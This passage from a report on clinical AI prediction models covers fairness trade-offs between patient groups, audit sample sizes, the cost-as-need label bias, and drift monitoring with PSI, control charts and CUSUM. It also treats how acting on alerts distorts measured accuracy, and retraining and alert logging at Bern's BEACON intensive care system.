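| Specificity | 64% (450 of 700) | 94% (810 of 860) |

The model is calibrated within both groups and has the same PPV in each, but it misses almost two-thirds of the cases in group B. Most of that group's cases occur among its many low-risk patients. The hospital could catch every case in group B by flagging everyone in it, but the PPV there would fall to 14%. With perfect prediction, every patient's risk would be 0% or 100% and the conflict would disappear.

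Another model might manage to equalise all three measures, but then specificity would have to differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which concerns scores for the risk of reoffending, gives the reason. In the notation used earlier for PPV, the share of non-cases that a system wrongly flags is

$$1 - Sp = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times Se$$

If two groups have event rates of 20% and 10%, and sensitivity and PPV are both 60% in each group, the system wrongly flags 10% of non-cases in the first group and 4.4% in the second. A hospital can therefore equalise any two of sensitivity, specificity and PPV across the groups, but not all three, unless event rates are equal or the system makes no false alerts.

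*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a similar proof that does not depend on a threshold. If a model is calibrated within a group, the risks it gives to the group's members add up to the number of cases. Let *y* be the average risk score of cases and *x* the average score of non-cases. Then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which gives

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

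Two groups with different event rates *p* can have the same *x* and *y* only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Because of this conflict, a gap in one measure is not enough to show that a model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups when their health differs. They suggest weighting the whole population to resemble a group in, for example, age or diagnoses, and then comparing the model's performance on the two. If group A in the example had group B's mix of risks, its sensitivity would also be 36%, so the gap comes entirely from the difference in mix. At Stanford, this method could test whether age explains the oncology gap.

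The method can also pass a bad model, because a model that ignores important symptoms in everyone may still treat similar patients alike. If the records are unrepresentative, neither the simple comparison nor the weighted one is reliable unless auditors know how the bias arose. Pfohl and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and US census data, so its value in a hospital is still uncertain.

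Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, argue that statistical measures of fairness are too narrow. They want organisations to make the case, with evidence from every stage of a system's life, that it is fair to everyone it affects, including clinicians. Their approach resembles the use of claims and evidence in Z-Inspection. For advance care planning, one such claim would be that flagged patients in every group have the conversation. A model that was equally sensitive across groups would do little for patients who need an interpreter if staff kept postponing their conversations.

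### How many patients an audit needs

If a model flags 24 of 30 cases in a group, its measured sensitivity is 80%. The approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{30}}\approx 0.14$$

The true sensitivity could therefore be between about 66% and 94%. A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 250 cases. Stanford's two oncologists saw 22 Hispanic cases in seven months, so reaching 250 at that rate would take more than six years. An auditor needs about 290 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%.

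Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 patients in primary care, 66 on the general wards and 19 in oncology. These sample sizes were meant for checking overall calibration, so finding no significant gap in most groups is weak evidence of fairness.

Looking at two patient characteristics together can reveal a problem that neither shows alone. On the oncology ward, sex made no significant difference overall, yet among Hispanic patients the model missed every man. But each added characteristic makes the groups smaller, and many of the combined groups at Stanford contained fewer than ten cases. Lu and colleagues advise against leaving such groups out, because that would keep them understudied. They recommend reporting results as fractions and deliberately including more patients from small groups.

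Eight of the ten survey responses named the quality of demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. Race in hospital records often differs from how patients describe themselves, and the category "Other" can cover people with little in common. Such errors tend to hide differences in model performance between groups. If a model has 60% sensitivity in one group and 80% in all others, but a quarter of the cases recorded in the first group belong to other groups, the first group's measured sensitivity will be 65%.

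The Stanford audit did not compare patients by language, and the Copenhagen emergency service also had no figures for callers who spoke little Danish. Auditors cannot make this comparison later if nobody recorded the information. At Stanford, about a quarter of the clinicians' answers in oncology and on the general wards had no matching Epic prediction, and about 45% had no matching Stanford prediction. This could distort the results if patients without a match differed from the rest.

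### When health costs stood in for health need

An audit can also miss a large bias if it uses the same flawed label as the model. The best-known example is the 2019 case of an algorithm that predicted costs as a stand-in for need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for a programme of extra care and referred those in the top 45% to their doctors for consideration.

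The algorithm was fair when judged by costs. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year, compared with $4,995 for White patients. However, at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year.

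Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the gap in health by replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it. They estimated that this would raise the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, since a patient needs access to a doctor to be diagnosed, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed the same pattern.

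They then trained three new models on the same kinds of data, changing only the label:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

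Changing the label almost doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if the programme is meant to target cost.

Doctors made the final decision about most patients, but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Doctors may have corrected so little because each saw individual patients and had no way to see the overall pattern.

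The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It and the researchers then tested a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%. The test used existing records, so it does not show that the change improved anyone's care.

The same reasoning applies to the surprise question. If doctors recognise approaching death less often in some patients, a model whose predictions match their answers will look fair. Comparing the models' scores with actual deaths would be a better test, though death is only a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit from the conversation.

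### Measuring fairness as part of routine monitoring

van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality*, built fairness measures into the monitoring of a model for intensive care units. The researchers, from Microsoft and Philips, used the model to compare each unit's actual deaths with the number expected from its patients' condition. Their system listed results by group in the same table as overall accuracy, so that anyone checking one would also see the other.

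The AUC was nearly the same for women and other patients (both 0.92) and across racial groups (0.92 to 0.93). It varied much more by diagnosis, from 0.82 after cardiac arrest to 0.96 for a dangerous complication of diabetes. The diabetic complication has a clear treatment and a more predictable recovery, so this difference probably reflects the diseases more than any fault in the model.

The most useful finding concerned how units kept records. Staff score consciousness from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15. They cannot score a heavily sedated patient properly, and some units enter a 3 anyway, which makes the patient look close to death. The researchers grouped units by how often they recorded a 3 and compared an older model with a new one designed to cope with this habit:

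| How often the unit recorded a 3 | Non-survivors flagged, old model | Non-survivors flagged, new model | Survivors wrongly flagged, old model | Survivors wrongly flagged, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most often (top 5% of units) | 91.5% | 89.0% | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| Middle 90% | 86.4% | 85.5% | 27.7% | 16.7% |
| Least often (bottom 5%) | 68.7% | 72.3% | 15.4% | 9.8% |

False flags halved in the units that recorded a 3 most often and fell by more than a third in the other units, so part of the improvement came from a better model overall. Sensitivity still differed by 17 percentage points between the units that recorded a 3 most and least often. The AUCs for these two groups were close, at 0.93 and 0.91, so someone comparing only AUCs would not have seen a gap of that size.

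van Schaik and colleagues did not show how many patients were behind each figure, which they say a later version could include. They also compared the models at only one time. *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting results by group at the threshold in use, since the AUC covers thresholds the hospital never applies. It would also monitor whether some groups get more alerts than others.

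Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, provide the missing evidence on change over time. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, and checked them every quarter until 2023. The data covered 1.74 million operations in the US veterans' health system. Some gaps between groups grew after the models were built. For example, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell further for Black patients.

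A gap between groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. The pneumonia model's calibration became more equal between the sexes because it worsened for men and stayed stable for women. Even this dataset was too small to analyze racial groups other than Black and White patients every quarter, so a single hospital is very unlikely to be able to follow small groups this closely.

### What to do about a gap

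Most of the evidence on remedies comes from models that nobody has used on patients. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published by November 2022. Of these, 86% reported that their method reduced bias, but each set its own criteria for success and none tested the result in clinical practice. Researchers may also have left failures unpublished. The review's counts need some caution because it lists the study by Obermeyer and colleagues as having no observable effect, despite the 84% reduction.

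The easiest remedy is often to recalibrate the model, adjusting its predicted risks to match the rates at which events occur. A hospital can do this without access to the internals of a supplier's model. But recalibration usually leaves the ranking of patients within a group unchanged, so it cannot help much if the model ranks them badly. When Davis and colleagues recalibrated their models for all patients together, some gaps narrowed, some stayed the same and others widened. Recalibrating the pneumonia model helped men more than women, probably because men had over 90% of the operations.

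Recalibrating separately for each group could avoid this, but it requires enough cases in every group. It also means using race or sex in the calculation, which may raise questions under anti-discrimination law. But Pfohl and colleagues show that including group membership improves predictions and calibration when the same symptoms or test results indicate different risks in different groups.

A hospital can also choose a different threshold for each group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, published in 2026, describes this as suitable for a supplier's model that the hospital cannot change. For models the hospital can retrain, the paper suggests giving more weight to under-represented patients in the training data. In *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, changing thresholds raised sensitivity in every group but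 lowered specificity and overall accuracy.

If the label is wrong, changing it is better than recalibrating to it, which reproduces its bias. But it is hard to find a label that measures need and is available for every patient. The supplier also has to agree to rebuild the model, and may have other customers who prefer the old target.

Collecting more data helps if the model was trained on too few patients from a group or on a different population. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, retraining a model on data from Maryland and Florida improved its predictions and reduced the differences between groups. But results varied widely between hospitals, so a model that is fair across a state may still be unfair in one of its hospitals. More data would not remove a gap caused by a real difference in risk. Any other gap would continue to affect patients while the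 hospital collected the data.

In the meantime, the hospital can switch the model off or stop relying on it for the affected group. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists when to pause a tool over fairness as an unresolved question, and in 2025 Davis and colleagues were still calling for explicit fairness targets for each model. Switching off a useful model harms the patients it was helping, and excluding one group may leave that group worse off than before if staff have come to depend on the flags. On Stanford's oncology ward, though, switching off the Epic model would do little harm, because it found only about a quarter of the cases and an oncologist could answer the surprise question in about two minutes per patient.

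## Detecting when a model stops working at a cancer hospital

George, Ellis and colleagues (2023) built a model for the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, described in *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, and monitored it in silent mode on live data for 77 days. Their checks caught a fault in the hospital's data that measures of accuracy would probably have missed, but they dealt less well with a loss of accuracy among Hispanic patients.

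### The model and its checks

Cancer treatment can cause fever, pain, infection and dehydration. George and colleagues cite research suggesting that 41% to 64% of cancer patients' emergency visits are potentially avoidable because they result from poorly controlled symptoms like these. Their model estimates the chance that a patient from the breast or genitourinary cancer departments will visit the emergency department within 30 days. It has 222 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, cancer stage, other illnesses and social conditions where the patient lives. Whenever a new laboratory result, vital sign or stage is added to the patient's record, the model finds the most similar past patients and outputs how many of them had an emergency visit.

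During the 77 days, the model made 14,465 predictions for 7,174 patients. Some checks were available immediately, while others had to wait 30 days for the outcomes:

| Check | Available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | At once | Dropped sharply for two weeks |
| Distribution and completeness of inputs | At once | Abnormal in the same two weeks |
| Average predicted risk | At once | Fell in the same two weeks |
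| Share of predictions followed by a visit | After 30 days | 7.0%, compared with 8.7% in the training data |
| AUC, overall and by group | After 30 days | 0.76 overall, compared with 0.80 in testing |
| Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome) | After 30 days | About the same as in testing |

The system automatically alerted the developers if the AUC fell by 0.10, either overall or in any group defined by sex, race, ethnicity or cancer type. It also alerted them if one group's AUC was less than 80% of another's. If a breach of either limit lasted two weeks, the developers would investigate and might retrain the model.

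### An outage in the data feed

The two abnormal weeks were in May 2022, when the feed from the hospital's records partly failed. The software converts missing values to zeros, so the model kept making predictions from incomplete data, and its average predicted risk fell. If staff had been using the system, some high-risk patients might have looked safe. George and colleagues say they would probably not have noticed the problem from accuracy alone.

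They measured changes in the inputs with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of values in each range with the share in the training data:

$$PSI = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here *e* is the share of training values in range *i*, and *a* is the current share. Suppose a blood test was missing for 10% of patients in the training data but is missing for 60% during an outage. The test's PSI is 0.5 × ln 6 + (−0.5) × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 1.3. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.25 is a large change.

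### A loss of accuracy at the limit

The AUC for Hispanic patients fell from 0.81 to 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.76), a drop that reached the limit of 0.10. George and colleagues do not mention investigating this. In their abstract, they describe performance as stable across groups, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.82, but this range leaves out Hispanic patients and the breast cancer department (AUC 0.73).

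The 80% rule is too lax, since it would accept an AUC of 0.64 in one group if another had 0.80. The limit of 0.10 is more sensible, but weekly figures for a small group are too noisy for it. The model made about 170 predictions a week for Hispanic patients, of which perhaps 12 were followed by a visit. With so few events, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.15, so by chance it would appear to fall by 0.10 in roughly one week in ten. Waiting for a second bad week removes most of these false alarms but delays detecting a real loss.

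### Changes in inputs, event rates and the link between them

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, a description of Stanford's software for running and monitoring models, distinguish three kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, label shift is a change in how often the event occurs, and concept shift is a change in the link between them. In their pure forms, they affect different measures:

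| What changes | Example | What stays the same | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The clinic takes on more patients with advanced cancer | The risk for a patient with given inputs | Distribution of inputs, at once |
| Event rate | Cases become rarer but look the same as before | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC | Event rate, PPV and calibration, after outcomes arrive |
| Link | A new drug prevents fever, so the same blood results carry less risk | Inputs and average predicted risk | Calibration at each level of risk, after outcomes arrive |

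Real changes often combine more than one kind of change. A change in the event rate alone would leave the AUC the same. George and colleagues suggest that the model's AUC may have fallen because there were fewer emergency visits, but unless the fall was partly chance, the mix of patients or the link between the model's inputs and the outcome must also have changed.

The US veterans' health system provides a clearer example of a change in event rate. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that predicts hospitalisation or death within 90 days for over five million veterans a year. Between 2017 and 2021, the event rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mainly during the pandemic. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the AUC stayed stable. With sensitivity and specificity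 unchanged, the lower event rate alone would have reduced PPV to about 14.9%, so it explains most of the fall.

A hospital needs to know which kind of change has occurred because the remedies differ. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, cites research in which mistaking a change in inputs for a change in event rate led to a recalibration that made calibration worse.

### Early signals and false alarms

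If a model that predicts 30-day outcomes starts to fail on 1 May, the hospital will not have complete results for that day's patients until the end of the month, and it will need results from enough patients to see a pattern. Until then it has to rely on the model's inputs and predictions, which can change a lot without doing harm.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, uses a model to select chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the results of a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. In a simulation, after 18 months the shift would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about 1% of them. The paper calls such errors clinically meaningful, but for most patients they were tiny. The monitoring had correctly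 detected a change in the model's input, but there was little reason to change the model.

If a hospital tests each of 222 inputs every week at the usual 5% significance level, it can expect about 11 false alarms a week when nothing has changed. A stricter level for each test solves this but makes changes harder to detect in small batches. *AEGIS*, which describes a monitoring system for medical AI, used such a correction for 34 inputs and reported no false alarms in 100 batches of patients from the same hospital. However, the system needed batches of at least 500 patients to recognise every batch from a different hospital, and the difference between two hospitals is larger than the change most hospitals will see from one month to the next.

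Another approach looks for changes that are likely to affect the predictions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, generate many slightly different versions of a model, all consistent with its training data, and count how often they disagree with the original. An unusual amount of disagreement on new patients triggers an alarm. When they applied a model trained on hospital patients from before 2018 to patients from later years, its accuracy hardly fell, and their method gave fewer false alarms than methods that look for any change in the data. But the method was unreliable with small samples. For a heart disease model moved to other hospitals, it detected 69% of harmful changes from batches of 50 patients, though this figure varied widely between runs.

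Most of this evidence comes from past data, but the Mayo Clinic has results from live use of a neural network that helps laboratory staff find leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 of 874 samples (3%) set off a drift alert. None met the laboratory's definition of real drift, which requires at least five samples on one day to deviate in the same direction. Most of the 26 came from patients with very many leukaemia cells or a different cancer, so the alerts were useful for finding unusual samples even though they were false alarms for drift. During validation, the network had classified about 400,000 lymphoma cells as normal in one case because its developers had trained it only on leukaemia.

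### A control chart for PPV

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital has to decide whether a bad month is chance or a real decline. A control chart plots a measure over time with limits that chance alone will rarely cross. Suppose a system produces 100 alerts a month and its usual PPV is 20%. The standard error of the monthly PPV is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

Limits of three standard errors therefore run from 8% to 32% and would produce roughly one false alarm in 40 years. But if the true PPV falls to 15%, the chance of a month below 8% is only about 1.2%, and the hospital would wait almost seven years on average for an alarm. Narrower limits of two standard errors, from 12% to 28%, would raise an alarm in about one month in six after the same fall.

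Combining months works better because it narrows the three-standard-error limits. With three months of alerts, the limits are 13% and 27%, a range that still includes 15%. With a full year, they are 16.5% and 23.5%, so the hospital would probably detect the fall, but only after a year.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is usually faster because it adds up small shortfalls. The hospital could compare each month's number of correct alerts with 17.5, halfway between 20 and 15, and keep a running total of the shortfall that never drops below zero:

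$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + 17.5 - x_t)$$

If 15 alerts are correct every month, the total rises by 2.5 a month and reaches 10 after four months. With ordinary random variation, an alarm set at 10 would take about five months on average to detect the fall and would give a false alarm about once every ten years. A hospital could accept more false alarms in exchange for faster detection.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, tested a chart of this kind on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using past data from a San Francisco hospital. The alarm went off in late 2020, but the chart indicated that the change had begun in May. Possible causes included new rules for giving anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic. The chart could not identify the cause, so someone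 would have had to investigate.

*Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, a 2025 study of software that outlines organs for radiotherapy, used control charts with rules for detecting trends. The charts showed only one lasting shift, in outlines of the upper arm bone.

### How treatment makes a good model look bad

All these charts assume that the outcome shows whether the prediction was right. Once staff act on the alerts, this is no longer true. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have had the event without treatment. Treatment prevents half of these events, so 20 occur and the observed PPV is 20%, although the alerts were right about 40 patients. In general,

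$$PPV_{observed} = PPV_{untreated}\times(1 - t\,e)$$

where *t* is the share of flagged patients who get the treatment and *e* is the share of events it prevents, assuming that staff treat patients regardless of their risk.

Treatment also lowers the model's apparent sensitivity. If another 60 events occurred among patients without an alert, sensitivity would be 40% (40 of 100) without treatment but would appear to be 25% (20 of 80) with it.

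If the hospital then improved the treatment so that it prevented three-quarters of events, the observed PPV would fall to 10%. The CUSUM chart would give an alarm in about two months, even though patients were doing better. If staff stopped responding to alerts, PPV would rise to 40% and the model would seem to have improved. A PPV chart therefore needs an accompanying record of how staff responded to each alert.

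George and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the model in silent mode. They expected that outcome measures alone would not be enough once clinicians used the predictions. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) uses simulated patients to make the related point that the usual accuracy measures do not show how many events the alerts would prevent.

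### Retraining on treated patients

Retraining can turn this misleading measurement into a real fault. In the example, a retrained model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the 100 it flagged. If the alert threshold is 30%, the model would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them, and 40% would have the event. The next retraining would raise the estimate to 40% and the model would flag them again, so the alerts could keep appearing and disappearing with each update.

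Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated the effect on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked, and kept sensitivity at 90%:

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death, once, after use | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
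| Building a model that predicts death after a kidney injury model was already in use | Specificity was 8% to 15% lower |
| Using both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second scenario is the most awkward for a hospital because a different system causes the damage. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records no longer show how dangerous certain symptoms are without treatment. The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about treatment and staff behaviour, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case.

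### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to record whose care the predictions influenced, as Vaid recommends in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* A record of alerts and responses does not remove the bias, but the other remedies depend on having that record.

Another remedy is to estimate what would have happened without treatment. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) develops methods for this and uses them to estimate risk in people who do not take statins. The hospital needs data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It also needs similar patients who were not treated, and it may have none if staff treat nearly everyone with an alert.

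Feng and colleagues propose monitoring only patients who did not get the extra treatment. This can work if the hospital has recorded all the relevant reasons for doctors' treatment choices, or if the bias from unrecorded reasons stays constant over time. But the method can miss a decline in the model's performance among high-risk patients when clinicians trust the model too much. In a simulation where clinicians treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the change was greatest among those patients, detection took much longer because few of them remained in the monitoring data.

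*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care the predictions do not influence. This gives the most direct evidence but carries the greatest risk to patients. If the hospital hid ten of the 100 alerts each month, four of those ten patients would have the event, and treatment could have prevented two. Over a year, that is 24 extra events, and the PPV estimated from the hidden alerts would still have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This would be hard to justify if the treatment is known to work, but easier when nobody knows whether the alerts help, as in the Copenhagen trial, which hid about half of them.

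### How often to retrain

Regular retraining works well if the model does not influence the outcomes it predicts. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of use on past data. Without retraining, the AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and a measure of calibration error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUC in 2024 was 0.838 and the calibration error was 1.8. Monthly retraining was about as good, so a hospital could avoid most of the work of retraining weekly.

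A hospital can also wait to update a model until it detects a change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their system compared the model's predictions in moving 14-day windows with earlier predictions, so it did not need to wait for outcomes. It detected a change in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but none over the pandemic period as a whole. It also detected no change when two hospitals upgraded a heart test.

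Updating the model after such a detection worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Subasri and colleagues report that it raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. This figure is probably a mistake, because it implies that the unchanged model's AUC was at most 0.56, close to chance.

Frequent retraining can also hide a decline from monitoring. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, retraining after a large change delayed the alarm by a median of 80 patients. After a small change, the alarm went off in fewer than half the runs, often because retraining had already corrected the model. That is a good result if the correction is real. In their nausea example, they found no loss of calibration in a model retrained after every ten patients. But they had set the chart's baseline with data from July 2019 to October 2020, a period that included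 the change they wanted to detect.

### A monitoring schedule

The following schedule is for a hospital with 100 alerts a month, a usual PPV of 20% and outcomes that take 30 days. The limits are examples, and a hospital should set its own before it starts using the system:

| What to measure | How often | What triggers a review | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for a test file with a known result | Daily | Any difference | Live use at the Mayo Clinic |
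| Number of predictions and missing inputs | Daily | Half the usual number, or twice the usual share missing | Silent mode at MD Anderson, weekly |
| Distribution of inputs and average predicted risk | Weekly, with at least 500 patients | PSI above 0.25 for an important input | Silent mode for PSI, past data for the batch size |
| Share of alerts that led to treatment | Monthly | A change of 15 percentage points | None for this purpose |
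| PPV | Monthly, once outcomes are complete | Outside 8% to 32%, or a CUSUM total of 10 | Past data, with a similar chart |
| Event rate, sensitivity and calibration | Every three months | Events 20% above or below the number predicted | Past data from the veterans' system |
| AUC and sensitivity by group | Every six months | A fall of 0.10 in AUC | Silent mode at MD Anderson, weekly |

The schedule should include calibration because it often worsens before the AUC does. Kolla and colleagues found poor calibration among veterans at the highest risk while the AUC was stable, and the paediatric model showed a similar pattern. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 analysis of four systems, also found that calibration often declined first, and that declines were associated with missing data and delays. The paper is described as a conceptual contribution, so it adds only a little support. Results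 by group need six months of data because shorter periods usually include too few patients, as with the weekly figures for Hispanic patients at MD Anderson.

Some errors do not appear in the records unless an expert looks for them. The Mayo laboratory therefore has an expert recheck 14 randomly chosen negative cases every month. If more than one of the 84 cases in six months turns out to be positive, the laboratory investigates. This is unnecessary for emergency visits or deaths, because the hospital can look up what happened to patients who had no alert.

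Nobody appears to have tested a complete schedule like this one or shown that monitoring improves patients' outcomes. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

### When to recalibrate, return to silent mode or withdraw

A review should start with the data. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* advises fixing any errors in the data feed before considering retraining, since many problems need only a small repair. At MD Anderson, retraining during the outage would have taught the model to treat missing results as normal. If important inputs are missing, the hospital should hide the predictions until it has repaired the feed. Someone needs the authority to hide predictions at night.

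Recalibration is suitable when the model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are too high or too low. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with the simplest correction, which shifts or stretches all the predicted risks, and retraining only if that fails. But the hospital first has to rule out treatment as the cause of the error. If successful treatment has reduced the number of events, recalibration lowers the predicted risk of patients who still need that treatment, just as retraining would. Recalibration would not help with the veterans' score, because that score ranks patients against one another and the top 10% would be the same people.

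If the ranking itself has got worse, the hospital may need to retrain or replace the model. *PRIME 2.0*, a 2025 checklist for AI in heart imaging, says developers should find the cause first and then repeat every test they ran before the first deployment. The new version should also run in silent mode before staff see it. Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models this way at Stanford and found that accuracy on live data differed from the estimates based on past records. *High Time for Pathology AI* says every update needs a plan for returning to the previous version.

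A return to silent mode makes sense when the cause is unknown and wrong predictions could harm patients. It also stops alerts from influencing treatment, so the hospital can again measure the model's accuracy without that influence. In the earlier example, PPV would rise from 20% to 40% within a few months if staff no longer treated the flagged patients. Someone who did not expect this might conclude that the model had recovered, when patients were having events that the alerts used to prevent.

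The hospital should withdraw the model if it cannot correct it by a date it has set, or if a fair comparison finds that the alerts do not help. Hospitals have temporarily switched systems off on weaker grounds, as one did with its sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The change in those alerts was obvious, so the hospital did not need to wait for outcomes or a formal test, but a fall in PPV from 20% to 15% would have been harder to notice.

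## A Bern intensive care unit that logs every alert

A hospital cannot tell how staff respond to a model's alerts unless it records each one. The intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern records the alerts from BEACON, software that warns of failing circulation or breathing. It recalculates each patient's risk score every five minutes. During a three-month pilot, the unit stored every score, including those too low to set off an alert. The records led to a new rule that withholds alerts in the first hour after admission. A trial of BEACON's effect on patients is still under way.

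### How BEACON works

BEACON has one model for circulatory failure and one for respiratory failure. The circulatory model predicts failure up to eight hours ahead. Circulatory failure means that blood lactate is above 2 mmol/L and the patient also has low blood pressure or needs drugs to support the circulation. Lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen. Respiratory failure means a low level of oxygen in the blood relative to the oxygen the patient breathes in. The circulatory model turns 25 clinical variables into almost 600 inputs, such as recent trends, and the respiratory model turns 18 into more than 300. Both models were trained on data from over 55,000 patients admitted to the same unit between 2008 and 2019.

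*Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier version on past data. That version flagged 90% of circulatory failures, 82% of them more than two hours ahead, with a PPV of about 30%. The published version of the study (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2020) gives an alert rate of 0.05 per patient per hour, or slightly more than one alert per patient per day. *RMS*, a 2025 paper on the respiratory model, reports that the model flagged 80% of failures with a PPV of 45%.

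For live use, the researchers chose a threshold that had caught 80% of failures in past data. After each alert, BEACON sends no more alerts about that patient for a set period, which was 30 minutes in the 2019 version. The current version lengthens this period each time if the patient remains at high risk. The hospital changed its record system in 2024, so the researchers had to match the new data to the model's inputs. They then tested BEACON on past data from the new system and ran it briefly in silent mode.

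Many of the same researchers also asked intensive care clinicians to predict organ failure. *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, by Burger, Pasquier and colleagues, reports early results in which the models did notably better than the clinicians. That is a reason to test the alerts, but they may not help. The Copenhagen model was also more sensitive than the dispatchers, yet its alerts made no significant difference.

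### The trial

The pilot patients were part of a randomised trial in four sub-units of the intensive care unit. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)*, a copy of the registry entry, half the sub-units use BEACON while the others provide usual care, and then they swap. No new patients join for two weeks around each swap. The researchers plan to include 1,962 patients.

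Syfrah (2025), another copy of the entry, describes the main outcome. The researchers compare each BEACON patient with every control patient whose illness was similarly severe on admission. If only one of the two is alive after 28 days, that patient "wins". Otherwise the researchers compare how many organ systems newly failed, and then how badly the circulation and breathing were affected. This provides more information than counting deaths alone, but a favourable result could come mostly from milder organ failure. The researchers expect to finish collecting data for this outcome in May 2027. With only four sub-units in one hospital, the trial cannot show much about how BEACON would work elsewhere.

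### What an alert log contains

The unit kept its records in a format called MedLog, a proposed standard for recording each use of a medical AI model. Its developers modelled it on syslog, the standard that computer systems have long used to record events. A MedLog record has nine fields, shown here with invented entries for a BEACON prediction:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Header | Record number, 14:05 on 3 February, MedLog version |
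| Model | Circulatory model and its version |
| User | The doctor or nurse who can see the output |
| Target | The patient |
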